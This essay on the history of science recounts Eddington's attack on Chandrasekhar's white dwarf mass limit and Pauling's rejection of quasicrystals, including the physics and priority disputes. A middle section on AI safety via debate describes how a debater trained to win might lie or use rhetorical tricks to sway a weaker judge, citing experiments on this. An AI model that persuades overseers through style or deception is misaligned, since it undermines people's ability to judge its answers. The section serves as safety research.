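# Eddington's opposition to the white dwarf mass limit and Pauling's opposition to quasicrystals

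## The two disputes and the problem of judging by reputation

Arthur Eddington and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar disagreed about the maximum mass of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star that has run out of nuclear fuel. Chandrasekhar, a 24-year-old Indian astrophysicist and fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge, presented his calculations to the Royal Astronomical Society in London on 11 January 1935. They showed that no white dwarf can be heavier than about 1.4 times the mass of the Sun. Eddington, the most famous astrophysicist of the day, spoke straight after him. According to MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute*, an article in the University of St Andrews' online archive on the history of mathematics, Eddington objected to the physical assumptions, not the mathematics. He wished for "a law of Nature to prevent a star from behaving in this absurd way". He repeated the attack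 that July at an assembly of about 300 astronomers in Paris, and again at Harvard in 1936, and he never gave it up. Chandrasekhar was right, and Wali (1982), in *Chandrasekhar vs. Eddington*, describes his limit as the mass below which a star ends as a white dwarf and above which it ends as a neutron star or a black hole.

Linus Pauling's dispute with Dan Shechtman concerned a kind of solid that crystallographers had thought impossible. On 8 April 1982 Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist working at the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese in an electron microscope. He saw a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry, which no regularly repeating arrangement of atoms can produce. He and three colleagues published the finding in November 1984, and such solids soon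 became known as quasicrystals. Pauling, an American chemist with two Nobel prizes, argued from 1985 onwards that the specimens were ordinary crystals that had grown together in different orientations. According to NIST's history *The Nobel Moment*, Pauling reportedly said, "There are no quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists." Shechtman was right, and in 2011 he was the sole winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

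Pauling opposed quasicrystals for about nine years, from 1985 until he died in 1994. Retellings often stretch this to decades, perhaps because 29 years passed between Shechtman's observation and his Nobel Prize. Pauling had nothing in print to oppose before November 1984. He kept publishing almost until his death, and in *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (Pauling, 1991) he still explained the new solids as twinned cubic crystals. Eddington's opposition lasted about as long, from January 1935 to his death in late 1944.

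### What a white dwarf is

Nuclear reactions in the core of an ordinary star keep its gas hot, and the pressure of the hot gas balances the weight of the layers above. Once the fuel is gone, the star loses heat, the pressure falls and the star shrinks. A white dwarf is a star that has shrunk to about the size of the Earth but has about the mass of the Sun.

Electron degeneracy pressure keeps a white dwarf from shrinking further. Quantum mechanics forbids two electrons to occupy the same state, which is roughly a position and velocity. When gravity squeezes electrons into a smaller space, fewer slow states are available, so more electrons have to move fast. Fast electrons press outwards whatever the temperature, so the star can cool without collapsing. Ralph Fowler, a Cambridge physicist, worked out this pressure for white dwarfs in 1926. Trimble (2011) points out in *Chandrasekhar and the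 history of astronomy* that Fowler's formula allows this pressure to support a star of any mass.

Chandrasekhar took relativity into account. In a heavier star the electrons move at close to the speed of light, a condition called relativistic degeneracy. Because no electron can exceed that speed, further compression raises the pressure less steeply than Fowler's formula predicts. Above the limiting mass, the pressure cannot balance gravity, whatever the star's size.

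That left open what a heavier star would do. Fowler and the astrophysicist Edward Milne, who read Chandrasekhar's early work on the limit, were sceptical of it for this reason. Eddington went further than either, saying that such a star would keep contracting to a radius of a few kilometres, until its gravity held in its light. He took this as proof that the formula was wrong, though Trimble rates his description as good a prediction of black holes as any from the eighteenth century.

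### What a crystal is and what a diffraction pattern shows

The atoms in a periodic crystal, such as salt, ice or gold, repeat at regular intervals in every direction, like the pattern on wallpaper. This repetition rules out some symmetries, including tenfold symmetry.

Crystallographers usually infer the arrangement of atoms in a solid from its diffraction pattern. They send a beam of X-rays or electrons through the solid, and the waves scattered by the atoms reinforce one another in a few directions and cancel in the rest. Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2011) compares the effect to light passing through a fine grating, with the atoms in place of the slits. Ordered atoms produce sharp spots whose symmetry reflects that of the arrangement, while disordered atoms, as in glass, produce a blur. Until 1982, as Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals*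 (2011) recalls, physicists held that only a periodic arrangement was orderly enough to give sharp spots. Shechtman's photograph had sharp spots, which meant that the atoms were ordered, but the spots' tenfold symmetry meant that the order could not be periodic.

A simpler explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together in different orientations and their combined pattern can imitate a symmetry that none of them has. Shechtman thought of this at once and spent the rest of the afternoon looking for the twins. His senior colleague John Cahn, by his own later account, told him to go away because these were twins and not very interesting. Pauling's explanation was thus the first one that competent people considered. This does not explain why he still held it in 1994, when Cahn had dropped it within a couple of years.

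### Why people judge by reputation

To check Chandrasekhar's result in 1935, a listener needed to understand both relativity and the new quantum statistics, and few astronomers did. The others could still notice who was speaking, how sure he sounded and whether the room laughed. These are credibility cues, which make a claim seem trustworthy without bearing on whether it is true. The equation for the pressure of an electron gas would be just as right or wrong if a student had attacked it instead of someone as famous as Eddington.

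Following such cues is still often sensible. No scientist can rederive everything they rely on, and famous scientists have usually become famous by being right about difficult things, so fame is a useful guide over many cases and takes almost no effort to consult. Earman and Glymour (1980) credit Eddington and the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter with making British physicists aware that Einstein had explained a long-standing anomaly in the motion of Mercury. A British physicist who took Eddington's word on general relativity in 1919, without following the mathematics, would have been right. Eddington had also written the standard book on the structure of stars. The obituary *Arthur Stanley Eddington* (1945) still called it required reading for advanced students and described his physical insight as "amazingly sound". Trusting his reputation would have misled someone about the limiting mass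 in 1935, even though it was as reasonable a rule of thumb as before.

Pauling's reputation is a little harder to judge. He won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the chemical bond and the structure of complex substances, which is close enough to crystals to give his opinion on quasicrystals some weight. His 1962 prize was the Peace Prize, so it is a mistake to treat "winner of two Nobel prizes" as double evidence about aluminium alloys.

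Reputation can also sway people who are able to check an argument themselves. William McCrea, a mathematical astrophysicist, was at the January 1935 meeting. More than forty years later he told Wali that Eddington's arguments had seemed superficially satisfying, and that "since they satisfied Eddington, I confess that I was content to let it go". Others accepted Eddington's conclusion without taking in his reasons. Trimble writes that most hearers left thinking Chandrasekhar had made a simple mistake in his calculations, which is not what Eddington had argued.

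Prestige may not explain all of the support for Eddington. According to MacTutor, many astronomers also found his conclusion more satisfying because it let every star end as a white dwarf, and no observation at the time could settle the matter. His fame, the appeal of his conclusion and the lack of data all favoured him, so their effects are difficult to separate.

### AI debate

Researchers who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar difficulty. Much of the training depends on people judging what a system produces, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, notes that this may become hard once systems match or exceed human abilities on a wide range of tasks. Debate is one proposed remedy. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, who worked on it at OpenAI in 2019, described its aim in *Writeup* as getting correct answers from experts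 when the evaluator is not an expert. McCrea's colleagues were in roughly that evaluator's position in 1935.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a debate between two AIs. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge who knows less than they do decides who won. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

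One of their examples shows how a weak judge might settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again points to the false part. With a range of about a million numbers, twenty halvings narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in a very large class that computer scientists call PSPACE. They call this an analogy, since real judges and debaters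 are less reliable and less capable.

In their modest first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Credibility cues such as reputation could not influence the judge, because it saw only pixels, which the debaters could choose but not fake.

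When arguments are made in words, a judge's prior beliefs can affect the verdict. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The honest opponent may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. A true but implausible answer could then lose to a comfortable falsehood. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies including majority votes of several judges, training for judges, and working out in advance which questions people cannot judge well. Early experiments with human debaters looked for roughly this kind of problem. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) report in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that these experiments mostly used simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling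 Favored in AI Debate?*, measure a debate design by how accurate its most persuasive answer is.

Some direct evidence shows that style alone can move a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as extra length or technical vocabulary that added nothing to the argument. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though none of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. The team had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so the tricks had already been selected for effectiveness.

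### Two disputes as test cases

The two disputes fit this worry unusually well. In both, the truth seemed implausible: a star that cannot come to rest and a crystal that never repeats. Both opponents were eminent, confident and quotable, and much of the audience could not check the arguments. The right answers are now beyond serious doubt, which is rarely true in live controversies. The disputes are also well documented. For example, the Royal Astronomical Society's meetings survive in more or less verbatim reports.

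These disputes differ in important ways from the debates that Irving and colleagues propose. Eddington and Pauling believed what they said, while a debater trained to win might not. The format was also worse. Chandrasekhar had no chance to reply in January 1935, and in Paris the chairman, Henry Norris Russell, sent him a note saying he preferred that he not reply. So if Eddington persuaded the audience, that may be at least as much evidence against letting one side speak last as against debate.

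The question is whether prestige and wit outweighed correct work in these two cases, and if so, for whom and for how long. Wali says astronomers rejected the white dwarf mass limit for many years because Eddington, a pre-eminent astronomer, had ridiculed it. According to NIST's history, Pauling was the only prominent opponent of quasicrystals left by about 1991, though he had outsized influence. Wali's causal claim most needs testing. An astronomer who ignored the limiting mass in 1936 might have been deferring to Eddington or waiting for a star that could decide the matter, and physicists who could follow the calculation had less need to defer to anyone.

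## How the white dwarf mass limit was calculated

### Eddington's puzzle and Fowler's answer

The calculation grew out of a puzzle that Eddington set in his 1926 book, *The internal constitution of the stars*. He asked what would happen to a white dwarf, such as the faint companion of Sirius, once it cooled. Atoms on Earth take up a lot of room because their electrons are far from the nucleus. Inside a white dwarf, heat strips the electrons off, so the nuclei and electrons can pack together far more tightly. Chandrasekhar's Nobel lecture, *On Stars, Their Evolution and Their Stability* (1983), put the mean density of such stars at between 10^5 and 10^7 grams per cubic centimetre, so a sugar cube of the material would weigh between about 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes.

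Eddington assumed that matter could stay packed like this only while it was hot. When the star cooled, the electrons would rejoin the nuclei, the atoms would swell to their normal size, and the star would have to grow to at least ten times its radius. This would take energy, because every layer would have to rise against the star's gravity. The energy that a star releases by shrinking is inversely proportional to its final radius, so expanding tenfold would take 90% of that energy. The star had already radiated much of it into space, and Eddington thought its remaining heat would probably not cover the difference. "The star will need energy in order to cool," he wrote. He called this a curious problem but did not think it necessarily fatal.

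Fowler asked what would happen if a small piece of the star were taken out and the pressure on it released. To expand into ordinary atoms, its particles would need enough energy of motion to overcome the electric attraction between the bare nuclei and the electrons. In classical physics the energy of motion is proportional to the temperature, so a piece that had cooled far enough would not have enough. It would have less energy than ordinary atoms have at absolute zero, and it is hard to see what it could turn into.

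Fowler's answer appeared in December 1926 and relied on a theory only a few months old. Wolfgang Pauli had proposed the rule that no two electrons can share a state in 1925, and in 1926 Enrico Fermi and Paul Dirac independently worked out how a gas that obeys it behaves. Dirac was Fowler's research student, and Fowler had communicated Dirac's paper to the Royal Society that August. According to *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940* (Bonolis, 2017), Fowler's paper on white dwarfs was the first application of the new theory.

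The theory divides the possible combinations of position and momentum into cells of volume h³, where h is Planck's constant, and each cell holds at most two electrons. In a cold, dense gas the electrons fill every cell from zero momentum up to a threshold. Even at absolute zero, matter at 10^5 grams per cubic centimetre therefore has two to four times the kinetic energy needed to overcome the electric attraction, so Eddington's star can cool after all. Fowler compared the cold star to "a single gigantic molecule in its lowest quantum state", which has energy but cannot radiate it.

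Eddington welcomed this. In *Stars and Atoms* (1927) he wrote that Fowler seemed to have removed the whole difficulty, although, as Bonolis notes, he added that something of fundamental importance remained undiscovered. He accepted electron degeneracy pressure itself, but later objected to the way others combined it with relativity.

### Slow electrons: a radius for every mass

Fowler's paper dealt only with how pressure depends on density. Fowler did not calculate the mass or radius of any star in it (Nauenberg 2011, *Placing Chandra's work in historical context*). Others did that over the next few years, and the main steps need only simple algebra.

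If each cubic centimetre contains n electrons and they fill every cell up to a threshold momentum p, then n = (8π/3)(p/h)³. The threshold momentum therefore grows as the cube root of n, so it doubles if gravity squeezes the gas to eight times its density.

Each electron contributes to the pressure in proportion to its momentum times its velocity. A slow electron's velocity is its momentum divided by its mass, so its contribution is proportional to p², and therefore to n^(2/3). Multiplying by n, the number of electrons per unit volume, gives a pressure proportional to n^(5/3). Nuclei supply nearly all the mass, and their number is proportional to the number of electrons, so the pressure is also proportional to the density to the power 5/3.

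Then compare this pressure with the one the star needs. To hold up a star of mass M and radius R, the pressure at the centre must be proportional to M²/R⁴. The density is proportional to M/R³, so slow electrons supply a pressure proportional to M^(5/3)/R⁵. Setting the two equal gives

R ∝ 1/M^(1/3).

A white dwarf of any mass has a radius at which the forces balance, and heavier ones are smaller. A star eight times as heavy as another has half the radius. The balance is stable. If the star shrinks by 1%, the pressure it needs to support itself rises by about 4%, but its actual pressure rises by about 5%, so it expands again. Chandrasekhar recalled in his Nobel lecture that astronomers came to accept the white dwarf as the last stage of every star.

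The lecture also uses a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun to show where the slow-electron formula breaks down. With two units of mass per electron, the formula gives a radius 0.0126 times the Sun's, or about 8,800 kilometres, and a mean density of 7.0 × 10^5 grams per cubic centimetre. The central density is about six times the mean, at 4.19 × 10^6 grams per cubic centimetre. The threshold momentum there is 1.29mc, where m is the mass of the electron and c the speed of light. The formula divides momentum by mass to get speed, so electrons with this momentum would move at 1.29 times the speed of light.

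Special relativity gives the electrons' speed as 1.29/√(1 + 1.29²) times that of light, or 0.79c. The published lecture has 0.63c, which does not follow from the momentum printed beside it. Someone may have left out a square root, since 0.79 squared is about 0.62. The argument is unaffected, because the slow-electron formula is wrong for a star of this mass at either speed.

### Fast electrons: one mass only

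When electrons move at nearly the speed of light, their momentum still grows as the cube root of n, but their velocity hardly changes. Each electron's contribution to the pressure then grows as n^(1/3) instead of n^(2/3), and the total pressure is proportional to the density to the power 4/3.

With this change, the pressure that the electrons supply is proportional to M^(4/3)/R⁴, while the pressure needed to support the star is still proportional to M²/R⁴. The radius cancels, leaving an equation for the mass alone, with one solution. The forces balance only at that mass, where they balance at any radius.

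This single mass is an upper limit because real electrons never all move at the speed of light. In a lighter star, the fast-electron pressure is more than enough to balance gravity, so the star expands. Its electrons then slow down, the pressure follows the 5/3 law again, and the star settles at a definite radius. In a heavier star, the pressure is too low at every radius, so shrinking cannot bring the star into balance.

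The two laws hold at opposite extremes of density, and real white dwarfs lie between them. Stoner (1932), in *The Minimum Pressure of a Degenerate Electron Gas*, calculated the pressure over the whole range. The slow law is adequate below about 10^27 electrons per cubic centimetre and the fast law above about 10^33. The threshold momentum equals mc at 5.9 × 10^29 electrons per cubic centimetre, or about 2 tonnes of matter per cubic centimetre if there are two units of mass per electron. At that density the true pressure is 77% of what the slow law gives and 62% of what the fast law gives. Both laws overestimate the pressure at every density. This strengthens the case for a limit, because a star too heavy for the fast law to support is also too heavy for the true pressure to support.

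### How large the limit is

A rough estimate of the limit takes only a few lines. *Neutron Star versus Neutral Star* (2022) gives the argument while discussing the work of the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Take a star of N electrons and, for simplicity, one hydrogen atom's mass m for each. Confined to a sphere of radius R, each electron has a space about R/N^(1/3) across. Quantum mechanics then gives it a momentum of at least about ħN^(1/3)/R, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A fast electron's energy is its momentum times c. The gravitational energy for each electron's share of the mass is about −Gm²N/R, where G is Newton's constant. The total energy is therefore roughly

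E ≈ N(ħcN^(1/3) − Gm²N)/R.

Both terms vary as 1/R, so the radius cannot change which is larger. If N is small, the bracket is positive and the star lowers its energy by expanding, until its electrons are slow enough for this formula to fail and the star comes to rest. If N is large, the bracket is negative and the star can always lower its energy by shrinking further. The change comes where the two terms are equal, at

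N ≈ (ħc/Gm²)^(3/2).

The quantity in brackets is about 1.7 × 10^38, which makes N about 2.2 × 10^57. That many hydrogen atoms have a mass of 3.7 × 10^30 kilograms, or just under two solar masses. The electron's mass does not appear in the formula because the energy of a very fast electron hardly depends on it. The calculation uses only the constants of quantum theory, relativity and gravity, and the mass of a hydrogen atom, and it gives roughly the mass of a star.

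The estimate needs two corrections, one of which is for composition. Electrons provide nearly all the pressure but nuclei provide the weight, so the limit depends on the mean molecular weight per electron, μ. If each electron supports μ hydrogen masses instead of one, the gravitational term grows by a factor of μ², the maximum number of electrons falls by a factor of μ³, and the maximum mass falls by a factor of μ².

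The other correction accounts for how density varies inside the star. To calculate it, Chandrasekhar used the theory of polytropes, which are model stars whose pressure is proportional to a fixed power of the density. Astronomers already had numerical solutions for them. With the power 4/3, the theory gives a limiting mass of 3.1(ħc/G)^(3/2)/(μm)², or about 5.76/μ² solar masses.

Modern textbooks give the limit as 1.44 solar masses, which assumes μ = 2. Chandrasekhar's first paper assumed μ = 2.5, which gives 0.92 (he printed 0.91). Yakovlev, Haensel and colleagues (2012), in *Lev Landau and the conception of neutron stars*, call that value of μ unreasonably high. Stoner's 1932 paper gives μ as 1 for hydrogen, 2 for helium and 2.53 for lead, so Chandrasekhar had in effect assumed a star made of something like lead. Astronomers soon found that stars contain a great deal of hydrogen, most of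 which a star has used up by the time it becomes a white dwarf. Correcting μ required no change to the theory. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of μ, so overestimating μ by a quarter had lowered the limit by more than a third.

### Who found it

Others published versions of the Chandrasekhar limit before Chandrasekhar did. In June 1928 Yakov Frenkel, a physicist in Leningrad, submitted a paper on what holds metals together, with a last section on "superdense stars". Frenkel did not cite Fowler or use the term white dwarf, but he treated a star as a ball of degenerate electrons and saw that the electrons would become relativistic. According to Bonolis, he correctly estimated that such a star had a maximum mass somewhat larger than the Sun's. *Electron Captures and Stability of White Dwarfs* (2021) describes his work as unnoticed for several decades, though Chandrasekhar did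 cite the paper in a 1935 footnote, for the pressure law.

Edmund Stoner, a Cambridge-trained physicist at Leeds, worked on the problem independently. In 1929 he calculated how tightly gravity could pack electrons together by comparing the gravitational energy that a shrinking star releases with the energy needed to squeeze its electrons. He assumed that the star had uniform density and that its electrons moved much slower than light. Wilhelm Anderson, at Tartu in Estonia, objected that in a star as heavy as the Sun the electrons would move at close to the speed of light, so Stoner's results were grossly wrong. Anderson's own attempt to include relativity was mistaken, but it produced a limiting mass of about 0.69 solar masses.

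Stoner accepted the criticism and, in a 1930 paper, redid the calculation with the correct relativistic pressure. Still assuming a star of uniform density, he found a limit of 2.19 × 10^33 grams, or 1.10 solar masses. He also showed that the mass increases steadily with density, so the value reached at infinite density is a maximum.

Chandrasekhar was 19 when he sailed from Bombay on 31 July 1930 to study under Fowler. He had learned the new quantum theory of gases partly from the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, who visited Madras in 1928 and gave him the proofs of an unpublished paper. He took the theory of polytropes from Eddington. His short 1931 paper, *The maximum mass of ideal white dwarfs*, cites a formula on page 83 of the book in which Eddington had posed the cooling puzzle. It also cites both of Stoner's papers, which Fowler had pointed out to him when he reached Cambridge.

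He modelled the star more realistically, as a polytrope, which takes into account that a real star is much denser at its centre than near its surface. His limit was 1.822 × 10^33 grams, so Stoner's figure was about 20% too high. Chavanis, in *White dwarf stars in D dimensions*, gives all three early values for μ = 2.5 and remarks that references to Anderson and Stoner gradually disappeared from the literature.

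### The exchange in *Physics Today*

Three writers argued in *Physics Today* in July 2011 over who deserved credit for the limit, after the magazine had marked Chandrasekhar's centenary with essays by the physicist Freeman Dyson and by Wali. Blackman (2011), in one of two letters, pointed out that Chandrasekhar was the third person to publish a limit based on relativistic electrons. He credited Anderson and Stoner with the idea that a limit exists, and Chandrasekhar only with the particular value for a polytrope. Nauenberg, in the other letter, also credited Frenkel and Landau. In an earlier article, Nauenberg had made a stronger case for Stoner, arguing that Chandrasekhar called the mass in his 1931 paper a maximum without giving a valid proof and needed several more months to find one.

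Wali (2011), in *Placing Chandra's work in historical context (Unabridged)*, defended Chandrasekhar's independence. Nauenberg had cited an August 1929 letter in which Chandrasekhar told his father that a paper by Anderson had anticipated his own. Wali replied that this was a different Anderson paper, unrelated to white dwarfs, and that Chandrasekhar did not start working on them until 1930. Wali inferred this from a list of papers in an earlier letter, and the inference is reasonable.

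They also disagreed about Milne. Nauenberg disputed the story that Milne had ignored the limit, quoting a friendly note of 2 November 1930 in which Milne said that the Royal Astronomical Society might well publish Chandrasekhar's paper. Wali answered that the note was about another paper. Wali's reading seems more likely, because ten days after the note Chandrasekhar sent the paper on the limit to the *Astrophysical Journal* in Chicago, which would have been odd if Milne had just offered to help publish it in London.

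Blackman's division of credit holds up on the main question. Wali quoted the physicist Werner Israel, who thought it "fortuitous" that such crude models had come so close to the right value. That is fair to Anderson, whose formula was wrong, but not to Stoner, whose pressure formula was exact and whose 20% error came from one simplification. Chavanis adds that a method much like Stoner's, which Nauenberg introduced in 1972, reproduces Chandrasekhar's whole curve very well apart from an overall scale. Wali's claim that Chandrasekhar had not hidden his predecessors' work is better supported. Wali had named Anderson and Stoner in his 1982 article, and Chandrasekhar's 1939 textbook mentions both. Nauenberg notes, however, that the history of the subject in Chandrasekhar's Nobel lecture does not cite Stoner's work.

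### What the limit meant for heavier stars

The fate of heavier stars had made Fowler and Milne doubt the limit, and it puzzled Chandrasekhar too. He said in 1977 that at first he had not understood what the limit meant. In the few years after he calculated it, he tried adding an incompressible core to his model stars, which would have let a white dwarf have any mass. Nauenberg calls this ad hoc. Wali replies that it was sensible when astronomers could see stars much heavier than the limit, and that a star of uniform density was no less artificial.

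Landau took the same difficulty as evidence against quantum mechanics. He wrote his paper in Zurich in February 1931, and it was published a year later. Yakovlev and colleagues conclude that he worked independently of Chandrasekhar but slightly after him. Landau assumed μ was about 2 and obtained a limit of 1.5 solar masses, closer to the modern figure than anyone before him. He wrote that nothing in quantum theory would stop a heavier star from collapsing to a point. Since heavier stars exist and "do not show any such ridiculous tendencies", he concluded that quantum mechanics must fail somewhere inside them. He also suggested that every star has such a "pathological" region, and that stars shine because energy conservation breaks down there.

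Landau's mistake was to treat heavy stars as if they were already cold. The Sun and its heavier neighbours are hot gas at fairly low density, so the limit does not apply to them while they have fuel. This was easier to miss in 1931, when nobody knew where stars get their energy. According to *On the Critical Mass*, Landau did not believe in the critical mass he had just derived, while Chandrasekhar never doubted it. Landau's case shows that a capable physicist could find the result incredible without Eddington's influence.

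Chandrasekhar had a better account of heavy stars by 1932. In a hot star, light contributes part of the pressure, and Eddington had shown that its share grows with the star's mass. Chandrasekhar worked out that electrons can become degenerate only if light supplies less than 9.2% of the combined pressure of electrons and light. In a sufficiently heavy star the share is always larger, so the star cannot become a white dwarf however far it contracts, unless it first sheds a large part of its mass. In 1934 he wrote that for a star of large mass "one is left speculating on other possibilities".

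Chandrasekhar's 1931 value came from the fast-electron law, which strictly holds only at the limit. For the paper he published in 1935, he used the exact pressure at every depth. He chose a density for the centre of the star, solved the equations outwards to the surface to find the mass and radius, and repeated this for a range of central densities. For light stars, the radius is inversely proportional to the cube root of the mass. At higher masses the radius falls faster, and it reaches zero at the limiting mass, where the central density becomes infinite. No real star reaches that point, because at very high densities nuclei start to absorb electrons and the pressure drops. The maximum mass of a real white dwarf is therefore slightly lower than the ideal figure.

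Chandrasekhar presented these results to the Royal Astronomical Society in January 1935. By then he, Stoner and Landau had each reached a limiting mass, using different models of the star or working separately. Their agreement was good evidence that the calculation was sound, but much weaker evidence for the relativistic pressure law, which all three had assumed. Eddington attacked that law, although in 1932 he had communicated Stoner's paper, which included tables of the same pressure, to the Society's journal. Nauenberg, who studied the letters between Eddington and Stoner, says they make Eddington's opposition even more puzzling.

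## Eddington's attack and the physicists' answer

### Before the meeting

Eddington already knew the calculation he attacked in January 1935. He and Fowler had examined Chandrasekhar for his PhD. While Chandrasekhar was working out the exact theory in the autumn of 1934, Eddington often came to his rooms in Trinity after dinner to see how the calculations were going. According to Bonolis, he also lent Chandrasekhar a Brunsviga mechanical calculator to solve the equations.

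Eddington hoped Chandrasekhar's work would help him in a quarrel with Milne, who had proposed that every star has a core of degenerate matter. Eddington's model treated the whole star as an ordinary gas. According to MacTutor, Chandrasekhar's finding that matter in a sufficiently heavy star never becomes degenerate gave Eddington the advantage. But it also meant that such a star could not become a white dwarf, and Eddington believed that every star eventually did.

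Weart (1977), in *S. Chandrasekhar*, recorded Chandrasekhar's memories of the last day. A member of the Society's staff sent him the programme privately, and he saw that Eddington would speak straight after him, on relativistic degeneracy. Eddington had never mentioned writing a paper during the evening visits, and he did not mention it at dinner in Trinity that night. He did say that he had asked the Society's secretary to give Chandrasekhar half an hour instead of the usual fifteen minutes. Just before the meeting, McCrea asked Eddington what people were to make of relativistic degeneracy, and Eddington told Chandrasekhar to expect a surprise.

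Chandrasekhar told this story 42 years later and misdated the meeting to 1934, so some details may be wrong. Shaviv (2013), in *The Discovery of the Chandrasekhar Mass and the Chandrasekhar–Eddington Controversy*, concludes that Eddington in effect ambushed him. The word fits, although Eddington had arranged for Chandrasekhar to have more time to speak.

### The meeting of 11 January 1935

Chandrasekhar spoke first. He showed his curve of radius against mass beside Fowler's, which falls more slowly and never reaches zero, and concluded that light and heavy stars must have different life histories.

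Milne commented next and, according to Salem Press' *A Surprising Snub*, said he had reached similar results by a cruder method. The remark is surprising because Milne's theory required heavy stars to have degenerate cores, but Chandrasekhar recalled that he had spent part of the autumn trying to persuade Milne and had largely succeeded.

Eddington then read his own paper. As Chandrasekhar remembered it, Eddington opened by joking that he might not leave the meeting alive, because he was about to say that the foundations of the previous paper were wrong. The Society's printed record includes notes of laughter in several places. The talk mixed jokes, an appeal to absurdity and a technical objection to the physics.

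### The joke about wedlock

In the best-known joke of his attack, Eddington said that the relativistic pressure formula combined relativistic mechanics with non-relativistic quantum theory, and that he did not regard the offspring of such a union as "born in lawful wedlock". In the published version he called the combination an "unholy alliance", but conceded that he could find no flaw in the usual mathematical derivation.

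The joke contained a real objection. If a formula takes its energies from one theory and its rule for counting states from another, and the two theories contradict each other, the result may be nonsense. The quantum mechanics of 1926 did ignore relativity. But in 1928 Dirac published a relativistic equation for the electron, and in that theory a free electron has exactly the energy that Stoner and Chandrasekhar had used. So the objection had had an answer for about seven years when Eddington raised it. An astronomer who had not followed Dirac's work would have remembered the joke without knowing this.

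### The appeal to absurdity

Eddington's appeal to absurdity had the form of a serious argument. The formula implied that a star could shrink until its gravity held in its light, and he called this almost a *reductio ad absurdum*, meaning that a formula that leads to an impossible result must be wrong. He admitted that accidents might save the star, "but I want more protection than that", so he asked for a law of Nature.

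Chandrasekhar himself suggested such an accident in his 1935 papers. A heavy star might throw off matter as it contracted until its mass fell below the limit, so that every star would finish as a white dwarf. He and Eddington therefore hoped for much the same ending, but Eddington wanted a law of physics that ensured it, while Chandrasekhar was content for it to depend on the star's circumstances.

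Eddington had used the same form of argument successfully before. Early in his 1926 book he pointed out that a star with a radius of 250 million kilometres could not be as dense as the Sun. According to Einstein's theory, its gravity would then pull its light back, and space would close up round it, "leaving us outside (i.e. nowhere)". Astronomers could see giant stars of roughly that size, so their density had to be lower. In 1935 he had no such observation. Nobody had watched a heavy star run out of fuel, so nobody knew whether it would collapse. Eddington rejected that conclusion only because he found it unbelievable.

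### The argument about standing waves

Eddington's technical argument concerned the kind of wave that represents an electron in a star. In quantum theory, an electron crossing empty space corresponds to a travelling wave. An electron shut in a container corresponds to a standing wave, which vibrates in place like a guitar string. Chandrasekhar, like Stoner before him, had used special relativity's relation between momentum and energy for a freely moving electron. Eddington held that this relation applied only to travelling waves, and so not to electrons enclosed in a star. Fowler summarised the objection in a footnote to the 1936 edition of his textbook *Statistical Mechanics*, and added that if Eddington was right, the formulas others had derived from the relation were meaningless.

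Eddington wanted to go back to what he called the "ordinary" formula, the 5/3 law, which he thought followed from relativity and quantum theory when they were properly combined. If the 5/3 law holds at every density, there is no mass limit. A star of ten solar masses could cool and settle at a radius of about 4,100 kilometres, a little under half the radius the formula gives for a white dwarf of one solar mass.

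Eddington also questioned Fowler's assumption that electrons move freely through the whole volume of the star. Fowler had concluded that this was correct, however incredible it seemed for matter so tightly packed, and physicists made the same assumption about the electrons in metals. Shaviv remarks that Eddington directed this complaint at Chandrasekhar and not at Fowler.

These objections deserved an answer, because relativistic quantum theory was young and nobody had measured the pressure of a gas at several tonnes per cubic centimetre.

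### How the physicists answered

Chandrasekhar and the Danish physicist Christian Møller replied within months. Eddington had let them see his manuscript, so their paper appeared in the same volume of the Society's journal as his. They wrote that they were "quite unable to follow" his arguments and showed that his own methods led to the formula he rejected.

Counting standing waves gives the same result as counting travelling waves, as the example of a cubical box with sides of length L shows. A standing wave has to fit a whole number of half-wavelengths between opposite walls, so its momentum in each of the three directions is a positive whole number times h/2L. For travelling waves, the usual method allows any whole number, positive or negative, times h/L. The allowed momenta of standing waves are therefore half as far apart in each direction, which would make the waves eight times as numerous.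 But all three whole numbers must be positive, which leaves only one eighth of the combinations and cancels the increase. With two electrons to each wave, both methods give the count that Stoner and Chandrasekhar had used, n = (8π/3)(p/h)³. The energies also agree, because a standing wave is a sum of travelling waves that differ only in direction, and an electron's energy depends on the size of its momentum, not its direction.

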